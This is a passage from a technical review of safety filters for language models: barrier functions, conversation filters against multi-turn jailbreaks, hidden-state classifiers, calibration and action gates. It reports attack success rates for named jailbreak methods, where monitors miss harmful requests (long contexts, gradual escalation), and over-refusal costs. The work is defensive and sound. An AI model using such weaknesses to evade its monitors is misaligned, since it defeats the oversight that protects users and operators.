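The dynamics are therefore approximate again. The full transcript would be an exact state, but nobody can compute the next one until the user and the chatbot have written their messages. Hu and colleagues also trained the networks on conversations with GPT-3.5 and then used those networks to protect other models, which may reply differently.

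A third network predicts how dangerous the next reply will be. For training, GPT-4o graded replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. The danger score $h(x,u)$ is the predicted probability of a 5 minus the highest probability among the four safe grades, so here a *negative* value means safe. The neural barrier function takes the worst case over the set $U$ of all reasonable next messages:

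$$\phi(x) = \max_{u \in U} h(x,u) + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a safety margin. The theorem says that the conversation stays safe if two conditions hold at every turn. No message in $U$ may lead to an unsafe reply, and none may lead to a state from which the message after it could do so.

Nobody can list every reasonable message, so Hu and colleagues add a corollary. If the message that arrives is the most dangerous one for both the present turn and the next, checking that message is enough. They then treat messages from known attack methods as these worst cases. The training data came from four such methods, and the main tests used three of them. In practice, a theorem about every next message becomes a check on samples from a few attack programs. The proof also takes a reply to be safe whenever the network predicts a safe grade, which assumes that the network makes no mistakes.

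The filter that Hu and colleagues run calculates $h$ for the message that has just arrived, instead of computing the maximum, and blocks the message if $h + \eta \ge 0$. Because it can block any message, it does not need a state that is safe against every possible one. But it does need an accurate prediction for the message it is checking, so its safety depends on the classifier.

### How well the conversation filter works

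Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful goals. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 results are for $\eta = 0.001$. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous.

| Without → with the filter | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 60.0% → 3.5% | 42.5% → 4.0% | 35.5% → 4.0% | 54.0% → 11.0% |
| Crescendo success | 56.5% → 26.0% | 45.0% → 18.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% |
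| Opposite-day success | 72.5% → 32.5% | 40.5% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 25.0% → 13.5% |
| Over-refusal | 0.4% → 2.6% | 7.8% → 9.6% | 5.2% → 12.2% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter helped in every case, but its effect varied greatly between attacks. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. Newer models have replaced all four, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

The filter lowered scores much more on MMLU, from 66.0% to 46.7% for Llama 3 and from 87.0% to 62.7% for GPT-4o. The scores fell because Hu and colleagues counted a blocked question as a wrong answer, and the filter blocked between a quarter and a third of the questions that each model had answered correctly. They suggest that this happened because general-knowledge questions without a preceding conversation were unlike the training data. With $\eta = 0$, Llama 3 still scored about 64%, but Crescendo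 succeeded 36% of the time instead of 18%.

A margin of 0.001 can matter this much because many scores lie very close to zero. In the conversation about heist films, the filter blocked a request for a plan (score 0.0002) and accepted a harmless replacement (score −0.0009). With a margin of $\eta = 0.001$, it would have blocked the replacement too.

Hu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on GPT-3.5. For each message, the attack sampled three versions and sent the one that the filter rated most dangerous. This raised Crescendo's success rate against the filter only from 43.0% to 43.5%. An attacker trying to get past the filter would send the version it rated safest, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate evasion.

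*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B, with $\eta = 0$ and seven attack methods. The filter reduced the average attack success rate only from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack and ICON each succeeded 7.5% of the time, but X-Teaming still succeeded 85.8% of the time and Chain-of-Attacks 87.4%. We would expect such large differences if the filter had learned to recognise particular styles of attack. The paper's own defence, which trains the model to reason about the user's intentions before it replies, reduced the average to 14.5% without a barrier function.

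Another approach is to calculate how likely a conversation is to stay safe. Multiplying the worst-case probabilities of safety for each turn gives a lower bound, but small risks add up over turns as they do over tokens. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tightens this bound by grouping similar conversation states and estimating the risk within and between groups. For GPT-4o, it certifies a probability of at least 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. Under the Crescendo attack, 78% of test conversations stayed safe for five turns and 62% for ten.

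The certificate formally covers only attackers who change at most five characters of a reference message. Crescendo writes entirely new messages, so its results are consistent with the bound but not covered by it. Safety in these tests meant passing a detector that looks for refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords.

### Rules that a program can check

Using text as the state solves the problem of the model's unknown dynamics for a token filter, but its designers must still specify which texts are harmful, and the filter still needs an acceptable token at every step. Specification is easier when the rule is precise enough for a program to check.

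*SpecGuard* (2026) applies this idea to conversations. It defines a violation using an explicit rule about the sequence of events over several turns, instead of leaving the definition implicit in a trained classifier. People can read and dispute such a rule, but a monitor still has to recognise the events in ordinary language, where an attacker can disguise them.

Computer code is a more favourable case, because its meaning is exact. *AGDecode* (2026) filters tokens while a language model writes a program, using a solver to check the unfinished code against formal constraints. It treats the unwritten part of a statement as a hole that later tokens will fill. The checks can be slow, and if the solver has no answer after five seconds, the filter lets the token through unverified. The paper recommends going back and deleting such tokens if a later check finds a violation, so the finished program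 is guaranteed to meet the constraints only if a later check covers them.

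## Can the property that matters be observed in the hidden state?

A solver can check computer code against a formal rule, but nobody has such a rule for most harmful text. Filters for ordinary language therefore rely on a classifier, often a latent classifier, which reads the model's hidden states and predicts whether the text is or will be harmful. The barrier theorem requires that the filter can measure the state and that the safe set is a function of that state, and these conditions may not hold for such filters.

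### What visible text reveals about the state

A system has *observability* if one can work out its starting state from its outputs. It is *reconstructible* if one can work out its present state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, apply these definitions to a language model whose state is the last $c$ tokens, where $c$ is the length of the context window. At each step the oldest token drops out and the newest one joins:

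$$(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_c) \;\to\; (x_2, \dots, x_c, x_{c+1})$$

After $t$ steps, the last $t$ entries of the state are the model's output, so an observer who sees only the output knows those entries. After $c$ steps, the observer knows the whole state, and an observer who also saw the prompt knows it from the start. The model computes its hidden states from these tokens, so anyone who knows them and has the weights can compute the hidden states too.

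This result does not hold for the user when the system prompt is hidden. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's messages, often without showing them. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different system prompts, each one token long, on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and had the models always choose the most likely next token. Even after 100 tokens, the largest group of prompts that produced identical text but different hidden states contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama 2.

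Two outputs that begin with the same text can also diverge later. The researchers built a hidden prompt for Llama 2 from vectors instead of words. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model gave the same opening sentence with and without the hidden prompt, so the user could not have predicted from it what came next. With the hidden prompt, the model then told the user to visit a link.

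The operator knows the system prompt and can read every activation, so in the textbook sense the operator measures the state exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that, for almost all weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same hidden state. In principle, then, even one unedited hidden state identifies the whole text that led to it. But two prompts can still produce nearly the same hidden state, and a classifier may be unable to use such a small difference.

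The operator of a language model has no known function from the state to harm, so somebody has to estimate one from examples. For a braking car, engineers can derive the formula for the safety margin from mechanics.

### How a latent classifier gets its labels

Developers collect exchanges that have been labelled harmful or harmless by people or another model. They run the language model on each exchange, store the hidden states from one or more layers, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. Running the classifier adds very little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear classifier on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion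 parameters.

The labels usually describe a whole response, but a filter needs a score at every token. BarrierSteer's training data gives every token the label of its response. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic explain the problem with this kind of labelling. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but only one turns harmful. The hidden states in the opening are identical, yet they are labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 50%.

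A classifier trained this way estimates what share of the training responses with a given opening are harmful. This resembles the probability of a safe ending, which would be a true barrier if anyone could compute it exactly. But developers often make about half of their training examples harmful, whereas harmful responses are rare in normal use, so an opening with a score of 50% may lead to a safe ending almost every time in normal use.

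Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by training SaP's classifier on the hidden state at the end of each finished text. Their filter, however, applies the classifier at every token, while the response is still being generated.

Anthropic's solution is to change how much each token counts in training. The program first averages the classifier's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each position. It then weights the training error at that position by

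$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three positions, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The classifier can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single high score accounts for most of the error, which is appropriate because one such score is enough to block a response. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most.

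### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic tested its linear classifier on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. In the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the linear classifier reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a slower classifier. The system then combines the two classifiers' scores. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

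Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the classifiers that Google now uses on Gemini. The errors depended heavily on the kind of input:

| Share classified wrongly | Linear classifier, averaged over tokens | Classifier that Google selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify |
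|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long contexts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless very long contexts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Neither latent classifier was trained on very long contexts. The simple one averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request has almost no effect on the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected classifier takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Taking a maximum over so many tokens can cause false positives. One variant caught every harmful request in a long context, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long contexts.

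Both companies' researchers also found that people who deliberately try to evade such classifiers sometimes succeed.

Good results on unfamiliar text don't guarantee that the threshold still works. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures only the order of the scores, and that thresholds are not comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose harmless texts score between 1 and 2 in the training data and harmful ones between 3 and 4. On a new kind of text, the ranges might be 3 to 4 and 5 to 6. The AUROC is perfect in both cases, but a threshold of 2.5 would flag every new text. A barrier filter needs the right threshold because that value defines the boundary of its safe set.

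Classifiers can remain useful when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined classifiers that detect when a model has mixed up which fact in its prompt belongs to which person or thing. Without retraining, they still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information changed. This held for all six models, and for five of them when two of these changes were combined. However, detecting such mix-ups is a narrower task than detecting harm.

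### Flat and curved boundaries

If the errors came from boundaries that are too simple, a more flexible shape would fix them. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) compared boundary shapes using the hidden states of Qwen3.5 9B and a public dataset with 14 categories of harm. Its alternative to SaP's flat-sided polytope encloses unsafe states in cones. Each cone has a tip, an axis and an adjustable angle, and at 90 degrees it becomes a flat boundary.

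On about 29,000 test examples, the polytope was 94.0% accurate and the cones were 95.6% accurate. This difference may have little to do with curvature. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower accuracy to the unequal scales of its constraints, which the program corrected for the cones but not for the polytope. The training program also turned nine of the 36 cones into flat boundaries. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each category, two flat boundaries were usually enough for 95% to 99% accuracy.

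Even with 94% accuracy, most of the polytope's flags would be false alarms if harm were rare. It flagged 6.8% of harmless examples and missed 5.2% of harmful ones. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, it would flag roughly 700 harmless responses for every harmful one it caught. In a separate test of 482 prompts on the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, adding a polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to only 84.1% and reduced the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

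The study tested only text like the training data and did not test steering. The boundary's shape may matter more for steering, since BarrierSteer's curved boundaries led to fewer harmful responses than flat ones did.

### When the filter moves the state

A filter that edits hidden states needs a classifier that is right about edited states as well as ordinary ones. Suppose the second and third components of a hidden state are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers produce text whose toxicity is the first component minus the third. A classifier that had learned to compute the first minus the second would be wrong after any edit that made the second and third components differ, but testing it on ordinary text could not reveal the error.

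The hidden state $(7, 5, 5)$ then has a toxicity of 2 and a classifier score of 2. The smallest correction that lowers the score to zero adds $(-1, +1, 0)$, which gives $(6, 6, 5)$. The score is now zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the text's toxicity is still 1 because half of the correction went into a component that does not affect the text.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a family of directions

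$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states with and without some property, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the hidden states vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that discounts this variation, which helps a classifier. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages, which is a common steering vector.

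For a fair comparison, the study adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions had the same side effect on neutral text. The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness, pushing along them shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the difference of averages. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of averages. The gap between reading and steering therefore depends on the property, and the study did not test harmfulness. This gap matters for filters such as LiSeCo because their smallest correction always points along the classifier's weights.

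A curved boundary has the same problem, because the correction then follows the classifier's gradient. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried both kinds of correction on models that run the same layers repeatedly, using classifiers that predict whether an answer will be correct. In these small evaluations, the outputs changed, but not in the intended direction.

There is also direct evidence that edits produce unusual states. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. There are finitely many possible prompts, so their hidden states are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never gives exactly another. We can infer little about classifiers from this theorem alone, because it also covers edits far too small to matter. But when the researchers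 searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models, they found none whose hidden states came close.

How far an edit moves the hidden state from ordinary states may matter more than whether it leaves them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that ordinary hidden states lie near a curved surface and that the later layers become less reliable as an edit moves the state further from it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested a related idea with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from one answer to another produced output probabilities unlike those the model normally gives. When the state instead followed a curve fitted to ordinary states, the output shifted smoothly through the neighbouring answers. A safety filter could follow such a curve,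 but its edits would no longer be the smallest possible.

A classifier's score can still be useful after an edit. LiSeCo and BarrierSteer reduced harmful text in tests, so the score and the text must remain connected to some extent.

### When harm depends on facts outside the model

Whether an answer is harmful may depend on facts that are not in the text. A security team and a burglar might send the same question about a lock. If the rest of the context is also the same, the hidden states are identical, and any classifier applied to them gives both requests the same score. If answering the burglar is harmful and answering the security team is not, the classifier must be wrong about one of them, however much data it was trained on.

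If a share $p$ of the people who send a certain request intend harm, any fixed rule for that request is wrong for at least $\min(p, 1-p)$ of the senders. With $p = 2\%$, answering everyone helps the 2% who intend harm, and refusing everyone turns away the 98% who don't.

This problem is common in cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests closely resemble valuable ones from defenders. Their harmless test questions included requests to check code for weaknesses and to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The three classifiers in the table flagged 7% to 14% of the harmless questions. Some of those errors may be avoidable, since the questions weren't identical to harmful requests.

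Harm can also depend on what happens after the model has answered. A list of a building's entrances may help a delivery driver or a thief. An agent that deletes a file does no damage if a backup exists, but its hidden state contains no information about the backup unless the agent has looked for one. Somebody can also ask for the pieces of a harmful plan in separate conversations, each with its own cache, so that no single hidden state reflects the whole plan.

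One reply is to include more information in the state. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that read each response together with its prompt was more robust than separate classifiers for prompts and responses. An operator could also verify who the user is, link a user's conversations, or have an agent check for backups before it deletes anything. These steps let the filter measure facts that were outside the state, but no operator can measure what a stranger will later do with an answer.

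Another reply is to choose a narrower property. Whether a response contains a working program for breaking into a computer depends on the response and the target system, not on who asked for it. A filter that refuses all such programs has a better-defined safe set, but it also refuses professionals with a legitimate reason to ask. Its guarantee would cover that kind of program, not harm in general.

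These limits apply equally to filters that read text. Hidden states are computed from the text, so reading them instead adds no facts about the outside world.

### Allowing for a bounded error

*Measurement-robust barrier functions* allow for inaccurate sensors by adding a margin. If a car may misjudge the gap to a lorry by up to 15 metres, for instance, its filter keeps the calculated safety margin at 15 metres or more. In general, a filter that knows only an estimate $\hat x$ of the state enforces

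$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - \big(a + b\,\|u\|\big) \ge -c\,h(\hat x)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ grow with the largest possible measurement error and with how quickly the other terms vary from state to state. The term with $b$ is needed because an error in $L_g h$ has a larger effect when the input is large. If the extra terms cover the worst case, the true state satisfies the ordinary barrier inequality, and the usual proof applies.

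With a language model, the operator measures the state exactly and the error is in the score. The same reasoning still works. Let $h$ be the true safety score and $\hat h$ the classifier's version, and suppose that they never differ by more than $e$. The filter can then apply the barrier inequality to $\hat h - e$. If this quantity starts at or above zero and the filter can always satisfy the inequality, it stays there, and so

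$$h(x) \ge \hat h(x) - e \ge 0$$

This would be a worst-case guarantee about the property itself, which is much stronger than a guarantee about the classifier's score. But it needs a value of $e$ that holds at every state the system can reach, including states that the filter has edited. Test accuracy does not provide this value, because it measures how often the classifier is wrong, not how far wrong it can be. If one harmful text can score almost as high as the safest text, $e$ must be so large that the filter could accept almost nothing. For harm, there is also no agreed formula for $h$ from which to calculate the error.

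Designers can use a margin without knowing $e$. SaP and BarrierSteer both train with a margin, penalising examples that are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. BarrierSteer can also require a minimum score at runtime, although Tran and colleagues set that minimum to zero in practice.

A runtime margin, like the one in the filter of Singh and colleagues, protects the classifier's score against small disturbances. This protection is proved only for the score, so tests are needed to show whether the margin also reduces harm.

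### Training on steered states

LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer learned their boundaries from hidden states that no filter had edited. A developer could instead switch the filter on, let the model finish its text from the edited states, and have people or another model label the results. The developer could then add these examples to the training data and retrain the classifier. In the three-component example, the edited state $(6, 6, 5)$ would be labelled with a toxicity of 1, which would show that the second component is not the one that matters.

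One round of retraining may not be enough, because the retrained classifier steers hidden states to new places. The developer has to repeat the process, and it may never converge. The edited states also depend on the prompts, so a new kind of prompt can still lead to states that were missing from every round. Retraining can therefore lower the failure rate in tests, but it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

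### Calibrating on past cases

Statistical calibration does not require a bound on the classifier's errors. The best-known version, *conformal* calibration, works as follows for a filter that blocks responses. The operator collects $n$ harmful responses and gives each a danger score, such as the highest score of any of its tokens. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of harmful responses, the operator sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

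$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The filter blocks every response that scores at or above the threshold. For a new harmful response,

$$P(\text{missed}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the new response comes from the same source as the 999 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%.

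The formula works for any classifier, but a bad one makes the filter useless. If the scores were random, the filter would also have to block about 99% of harmless responses. The number of examples also limits how strict the target can be. With 99 examples and a target of 0.1%, $k$ is zero, so the filter has to block everything.

Calibrating the threshold on examples bounds the probability of missing a harmful response. The bound holds on average over repeated calibrations, so a threshold set from one particular set of examples may miss somewhat more than the bound allows. The examples must be whole responses, because tokens from the same response are not independent.

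A filter that steers needs a different procedure, since changing its settings also changes the text. The operator can fix the settings, run the complete system on new prompts, have people judge the final text, and then use ordinary statistics to bound the rate of harmful text. If the operator records facts that no hidden state contains, such as who asked or whether a backup existed, the judges can consider those too. This approach therefore doesn't require the safe set to be a function of the hidden state.

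It does require future cases to resemble the calibration data, and even ordinary traffic can differ from that data. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On real traffic, it refused 0.038%, a difference that favoured the operator.

For harmful requests, the difference can be far larger. In Google's test, the simple linear classifier, using the same threshold throughout, missed 13.7% of short harmful requests and 99.1% of those in very long contexts. An operator who calibrated it only on short requests would have a valid bound for those requests and almost no protection against long ones. An operator who knows how the mixture of requests has changed can correct the bound by reweighting the calibration examples, provided the examples include every kind of request. But attackers can choose kinds of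 requests that the operator has never collected.

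## Is there always a safe action, and what can serve as a fallback?

Even with a perfect classifier, a filter fails if no acceptable action is available. The barrier theorem requires that the system start in the safe set and that every safe state have some allowed input that satisfies the inequality. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends largely on what the filter can fall back on when it rejects the model's proposal.

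### When no input is acceptable

Several constraints together can rule out every action, even if each alone allows some. Suppose a model's only plausible next tokens are A, B and C. If a toxicity filter rejects A and B, and a filter against leaking private data rejects C, the model has no token to choose. CBF-LLM can end up with no allowed token even with a single constraint.

Merging constraints into one barrier, as BarrierSteer does, doesn't resolve conflicts between them. If one constraint requires $x \ge 1$ and another requires $x \le -1$, the merged barrier is negative everywhere. At $x = 0$ the gradients of the two constraints cancel, so the merged gradient is zero and the correction formula divides by zero. Engineers often relax the less important constraint, allowing the optimizer to violate it by as little as possible. The optimization problem then always has a solution, but the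 proof no longer covers the relaxed constraint.

A prompt can also put the system outside the safe set before the filter acts. Suppose a user pastes in a hateful message and asks for help writing a calm reply. A filter that scores the whole text might start at −0.8. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the barrier inequality requires a score of at least −0.4 after one token and −0.2 after two, and there may be no token that raises the score that much while the hateful message remains in the text. If the filter scores only the model's words, every reply starts in the safe set, but "Yes, do it" then gets the same score whether the user's question makes it harmless or dangerous.

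### Refusal as a backup controller

In a simplex system, the backup must be able to keep the system safe from the moment it takes over. For a chatbot, the obvious backup is a fixed refusal. It is always available because a program can print it without the language model, and it is easy to check in advance because it is a single sentence.

Suppose "safe" means only that no harmful text reaches the user, and the software holds back each reply until the monitor has checked it. Refusal is then a safe fallback from every state, because the software can always discard the reply and send a refusal instead. The simplex proof becomes almost trivial, and safety depends entirely on whether the monitor recognises harmful replies.

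Many chatbots show text as they generate it, and a refusal cannot undo what the user has already read. If the monitor flags a ten-step poison recipe at step eight, the user already has seven steps. Holding back the whole reply avoids this, but at 50 tokens per second the user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. A shorter delay helps only if the monitor detects the danger within that time.

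Refusing can also do harm. If someone asks what to do because a friend has stopped breathing, a refusal leaves them without instructions they urgently need. Under a safety requirement that covers the consequences of refusing, this would be a failure, so refusal would not be a safe action in every state. Operators could instead use a reviewed message with an emergency number. But the right number depends on the country and the right advice depends on the emergency, so a more helpful fallback is harder to verify than a refusal.

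### Stopping halfway

After an agent stops, the world either stays as the agent left it or keeps changing. An agent that has cancelled a traveller's old flight should probably not stop before booking the new one.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that some rules cannot be enforced by any gate that only allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the gate has allowed a payment, it cannot take the money back or make the agent confirm. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, so designers should combine such steps into one action where possible.

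Physical systems often can't wait. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer causes the crash.

### Learning to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a filter that replaces a dangerous action with a better one instead of refusing. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by wording. A margin $\ell(s)$ measures how far the state of the world $s$ is from failure. The agent sees the world only through text, so the filter works with a latent state $z$, which encodes the agent's recent observations and actions. The safety value function is

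$$V(z) = \max_{\text{policies}}\;\min_{t}\;\ell(s_t)$$

This is the function from reachability analysis, now applied to states described in text, so a negative value again means that failure is unavoidable. The filter rates each proposed action $a$ by

$$Q(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s'),\;\mathbb{E}[V(z')]\big\}$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states. It passes the action if the rating is above zero and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest rating.

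An experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows how an agent can pass the point of no return without detecting it. A shopping agent had to get a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. In their example, the cart held seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. Only the total at checkout counts, so the value of a state is the best margin the agent can still reach by then. At the start, the agent could have kept the two cheapest items for $31.46, which gives a value of $18.54.

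An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B first removed the $68.50 and $23.95 items, which left the value unchanged. It then removed the $14.47 item. The two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together, so the value fell to −$0.99. The agent still had two removals left, but it could no longer meet the budget, and its final cart cost $118.98. A correct filter would have blocked the third removal, even though it made the cart cheaper.

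Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for most text descriptions, so Pandya and colleagues learn it by reinforcement learning. They fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B in a simulator, where it tries actions, observes the margins that follow and adjusts its ratings towards

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\min\big\{\ell(s'),\;\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\big\}$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor $\gamma$ helps the training converge. They call the resulting filter ReGuard.

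### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles on a bounded track. Every half second, the controller reads a text description of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car cannot brake. ReGuard was also trained to reach the end of the track. The table shows how each controller did when it drove by itself:

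| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter that knows the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy the reference filter's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

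ReGuard performed nearly as well as the reference filter although it read only text, and it did far better than much larger general-purpose models. But those models had not been trained on the task, and newer ones may do better. Even the reference filter failed in 13.2% of runs, though in some of them a crash may have been unavoidable from the starting state.

Pandya and colleagues then let three Llama models drive and had ReGuard take over only when it rated their action as unsafe. ReGuard raised the success rate of all three models more than any other filter did. A version of the LlamaGuard classifier trained for this task had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, which can't be done with a real moving car. With this classifier, the success rate was no higher than with no filter.

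Giving that classifier a recovery policy helped little, even when the policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs by itself. The classifier had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm too late for steering to prevent one. A backup therefore needs a monitor that accounts for how much time the backup requires.

In the shopping test, ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also did so for seven, without special training, and the three smaller Llama models did so for four or five. The test used only eight carts, so these differences are weak evidence.

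In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The reference filter gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so this test measured only how well it persuaded the driver.

### What learning does to the guarantee

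If $V$ were exact and the next state certain, this filter would have the same guarantee as one based on reachability analysis. Pandya and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for the learned version. In the driving test, ReGuard correctly classified 99% of the actions from which its own recovery would succeed, but only 56% of those from which it would fail. A simplex proof requires the monitor to catch 100% of the failures, because it must never accept an action from which the backup can't recover.

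The formulas also weaken the guarantee. The rating averages over possible next states. If an action leads to a value of +3 or −1 with equal probability, the average is +1 and the filter allows it, although half of those runs can no longer avoid failure. The discount can hide distant failures too. Suppose the margin stays at 10 for the next ten steps and is −1 from then on, whatever the agent does. The true value is −1, but the training formula gives about +0.05.

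The method also needs a simulator that shows which actions end in failure. Simulators exist for driving and shopping carts, but no simulator reliably predicts what a stranger will do with an answer. Pandya and colleagues suggest using conformal calibration after training to get a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee would hold only for situations like those in the calibration data.

### Actions with known effects

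The problem is much easier when safety depends on actions that a program can recognise exactly. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $500 a day. The gate keeps a running total, and the barrier is

$$h = 500 - \text{amount transferred today}$$

If the agent has already transferred $450 that day, the gate allows a further transfer of $30 but blocks one of $80. Blocking a transfer leaves $h$ unchanged, so a safe action always exists. Each day also starts with $h = 500$, so the gate meets both conditions, and the day's total never exceeds $500, whatever the language model proposes.

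Ray describes exactly which rules such a gate can enforce without blocking any permitted sequence of actions. To qualify, a rule must be one whose every violation becomes certain after finitely many actions, and the gate must be able to detect that point from what it stores. Spending caps qualify, as does a rule that an agent may send nothing after the user withdraws permission. "Never email personal data to a stranger" qualifies only if the gate has a reliable way to identify personal data.

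*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is an early system of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the user must confirm. Hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with delays of milliseconds. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robots caught only 71% of the dangerous actions, though 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous. A gate enforces its rules exactly as written, so it does not stop dangerous actions that the rules miss.

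*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates that decide within microseconds without calling a language model, but it warns that such a gate will enforce any defect in its rules exactly as written. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates can raise task success, because they block calls that would silently corrupt data and make the task impossible to finish.

### Trying an action before it counts

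A shell command is harder to check than a bank transfer, because a single line can start a script that reads files and contacts websites. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. A monitor then translates what the command did into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload". If the policy allows all of them, the system applies the changes. Otherwise, it falls back to discarding them, which leaves no half-finished command behind but cannot reverse commands that the monitor approved earlier.

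The monitor also tracks where sensitive data goes. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers into the report file and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor allows the first and blocks the second because the report by then contains the confidential list.

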